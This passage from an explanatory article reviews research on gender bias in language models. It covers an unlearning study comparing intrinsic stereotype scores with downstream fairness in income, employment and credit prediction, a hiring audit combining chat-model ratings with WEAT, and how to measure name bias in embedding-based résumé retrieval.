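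Arzaghi and colleagues then used the models to predict people's income, employment and credit risk from descriptions that stated their sex. The table shows the intrinsic gap and one of the three downstream measures, equalised odds, for models fine-tuned as classifiers. Zero would be perfectly fair in every column:

| Model | Stereotype gap | Income | Employment | Credit risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
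| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.275 → 0.265 | 0.130 → 0.240 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.258 → 0.244 | 0.221 → 0.167 |
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.399 → 0.362 | 0.318 → 0.288 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

Unlearning removed 85% to 93% of the stereotype gap, but only 4% to 11% of the downstream gaps for income and employment. Results were erratic for credit risk, the smallest dataset, where Llama's gap nearly doubled and Phi's halved.

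Arzaghi and colleagues also used two other fairness measures and a second setup, in which the language model stays frozen and supplies vectors to a simple classifier. Across both setups, fairness improved in 47 of the 54 comparisons, and six of the seven where it got worse were on credit risk. In the fine-tuned classifiers, the improvements in demographic parity and equalised odds were significant (p = 0.019 for each), but the improvement in accuracy parity, the difference in overall accuracy between men and women, was not (p = 0.089). These tests treat nine combinations of model and dataset as independent, which probably makes the p-values somewhat too small.

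Upstream debiasing worked better here than it did for Steed and colleagues. One possible reason is that the questions about loans and money resemble the final tasks. Another is that Arzaghi and colleagues fine-tuned the classifiers with LoRA, which trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so fine-tuning could not overwrite the debiasing.

The study does not support using an intrinsic score in place of a downstream test. Arzaghi and colleagues state that they did not establish a direct or steadily increasing relationship between the two kinds of bias. They tested only one unlearned version of each model downstream, so the results cannot show whether a larger reduction in the stereotype gap leads to fairer decisions. They also had no control model with the same amount of extra training on neutral questions. Such a control matters because extra training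 alone produced most of the improvement in Jin and colleagues' results.

### Hiring and retrieval

Researchers still use WEAT. Kitahara and Yamaguchi included it in an audit of AI for recruitment, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). They asked six small chat models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The candidates' profiles were identical except for gender. Half of the 40 job postings used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and the other half used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive".

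Women received an average rating of 6.72 for the competitive jobs and 7.53 for the collaborative ones, while men received 6.85 and 7.11. Most of the difference between the sexes was therefore an advantage for women in stereotypically female work, where they scored 0.42 points above men, compared with 0.13 points below men for the competitive jobs. Kitahara and Yamaguchi instead describe the result as a penalty for women when a posting uses competitive language, because women's ratings differed significantly between the two kinds of posting and men's did not.

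Kitahara and Yamaguchi then ran WEAT with the postings as targets and Caliskan and colleagues' male and female words as attributes. The competitive postings were closer to the male words, with effect sizes (d) between 1.01 and 1.45. However, the vectors for this test came from two embedding models, versions of Gemma and Qwen, not from the chat models that rated the candidates. The researchers acknowledge that this is only indirect evidence. It shows that different models contain similar stereotypes, but not that the association caused the ratings.

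The study's results also give a reason for caution, because a strong association in one model did not identify the text that changed another model's behaviour. With job titles alone, WEAT gave d values of 1.42 and 1.45, among the highest in the study. Yet when the chat models saw only the titles, their ratings of women and men did not differ significantly between the two kinds of job. The effect on women's ratings came mainly from the descriptions, for which one of the embedding models had the study's lowest d, 1.01.

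Embedding models also matter on their own because many search systems use them for retrieval. A résumé search system, for example, turns a job posting and every résumé into vectors, then ranks the résumés by their cosine similarity to the posting. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2024 audit of résumé retrieval by Wilson and Caliskan, which found that the system favoured names associated with White people in 85% of comparisons and that Black men fared worst.

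Here an association test can come much closer to measuring the harm itself, because the product acts on the cosines directly, with no classifier in between. An evaluator can take one résumé, change only the name, and compute

cos(posting, résumé with name 1) − cos(posting, résumé with name 2)

This is WEAT's association score s for the posting, with a single résumé replacing each set of attribute words. A standard WEAT with words such as "he" and "daughter" is less informative because the system never compares a posting with those words alone.

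The effect size d would still be the wrong summary. Suppose a résumé has a cosine of 0.712 with the posting under one name and 0.709 under another. The change of name lowers the candidate's rank by 40 places if 40 other résumés fall between these values, and has no effect on it if none do. The effect depends on how close the applicants' scores are to each other, which d does not measure. The evaluator should instead swap the names on real résumés and count how often this changes who makes the shortlist.
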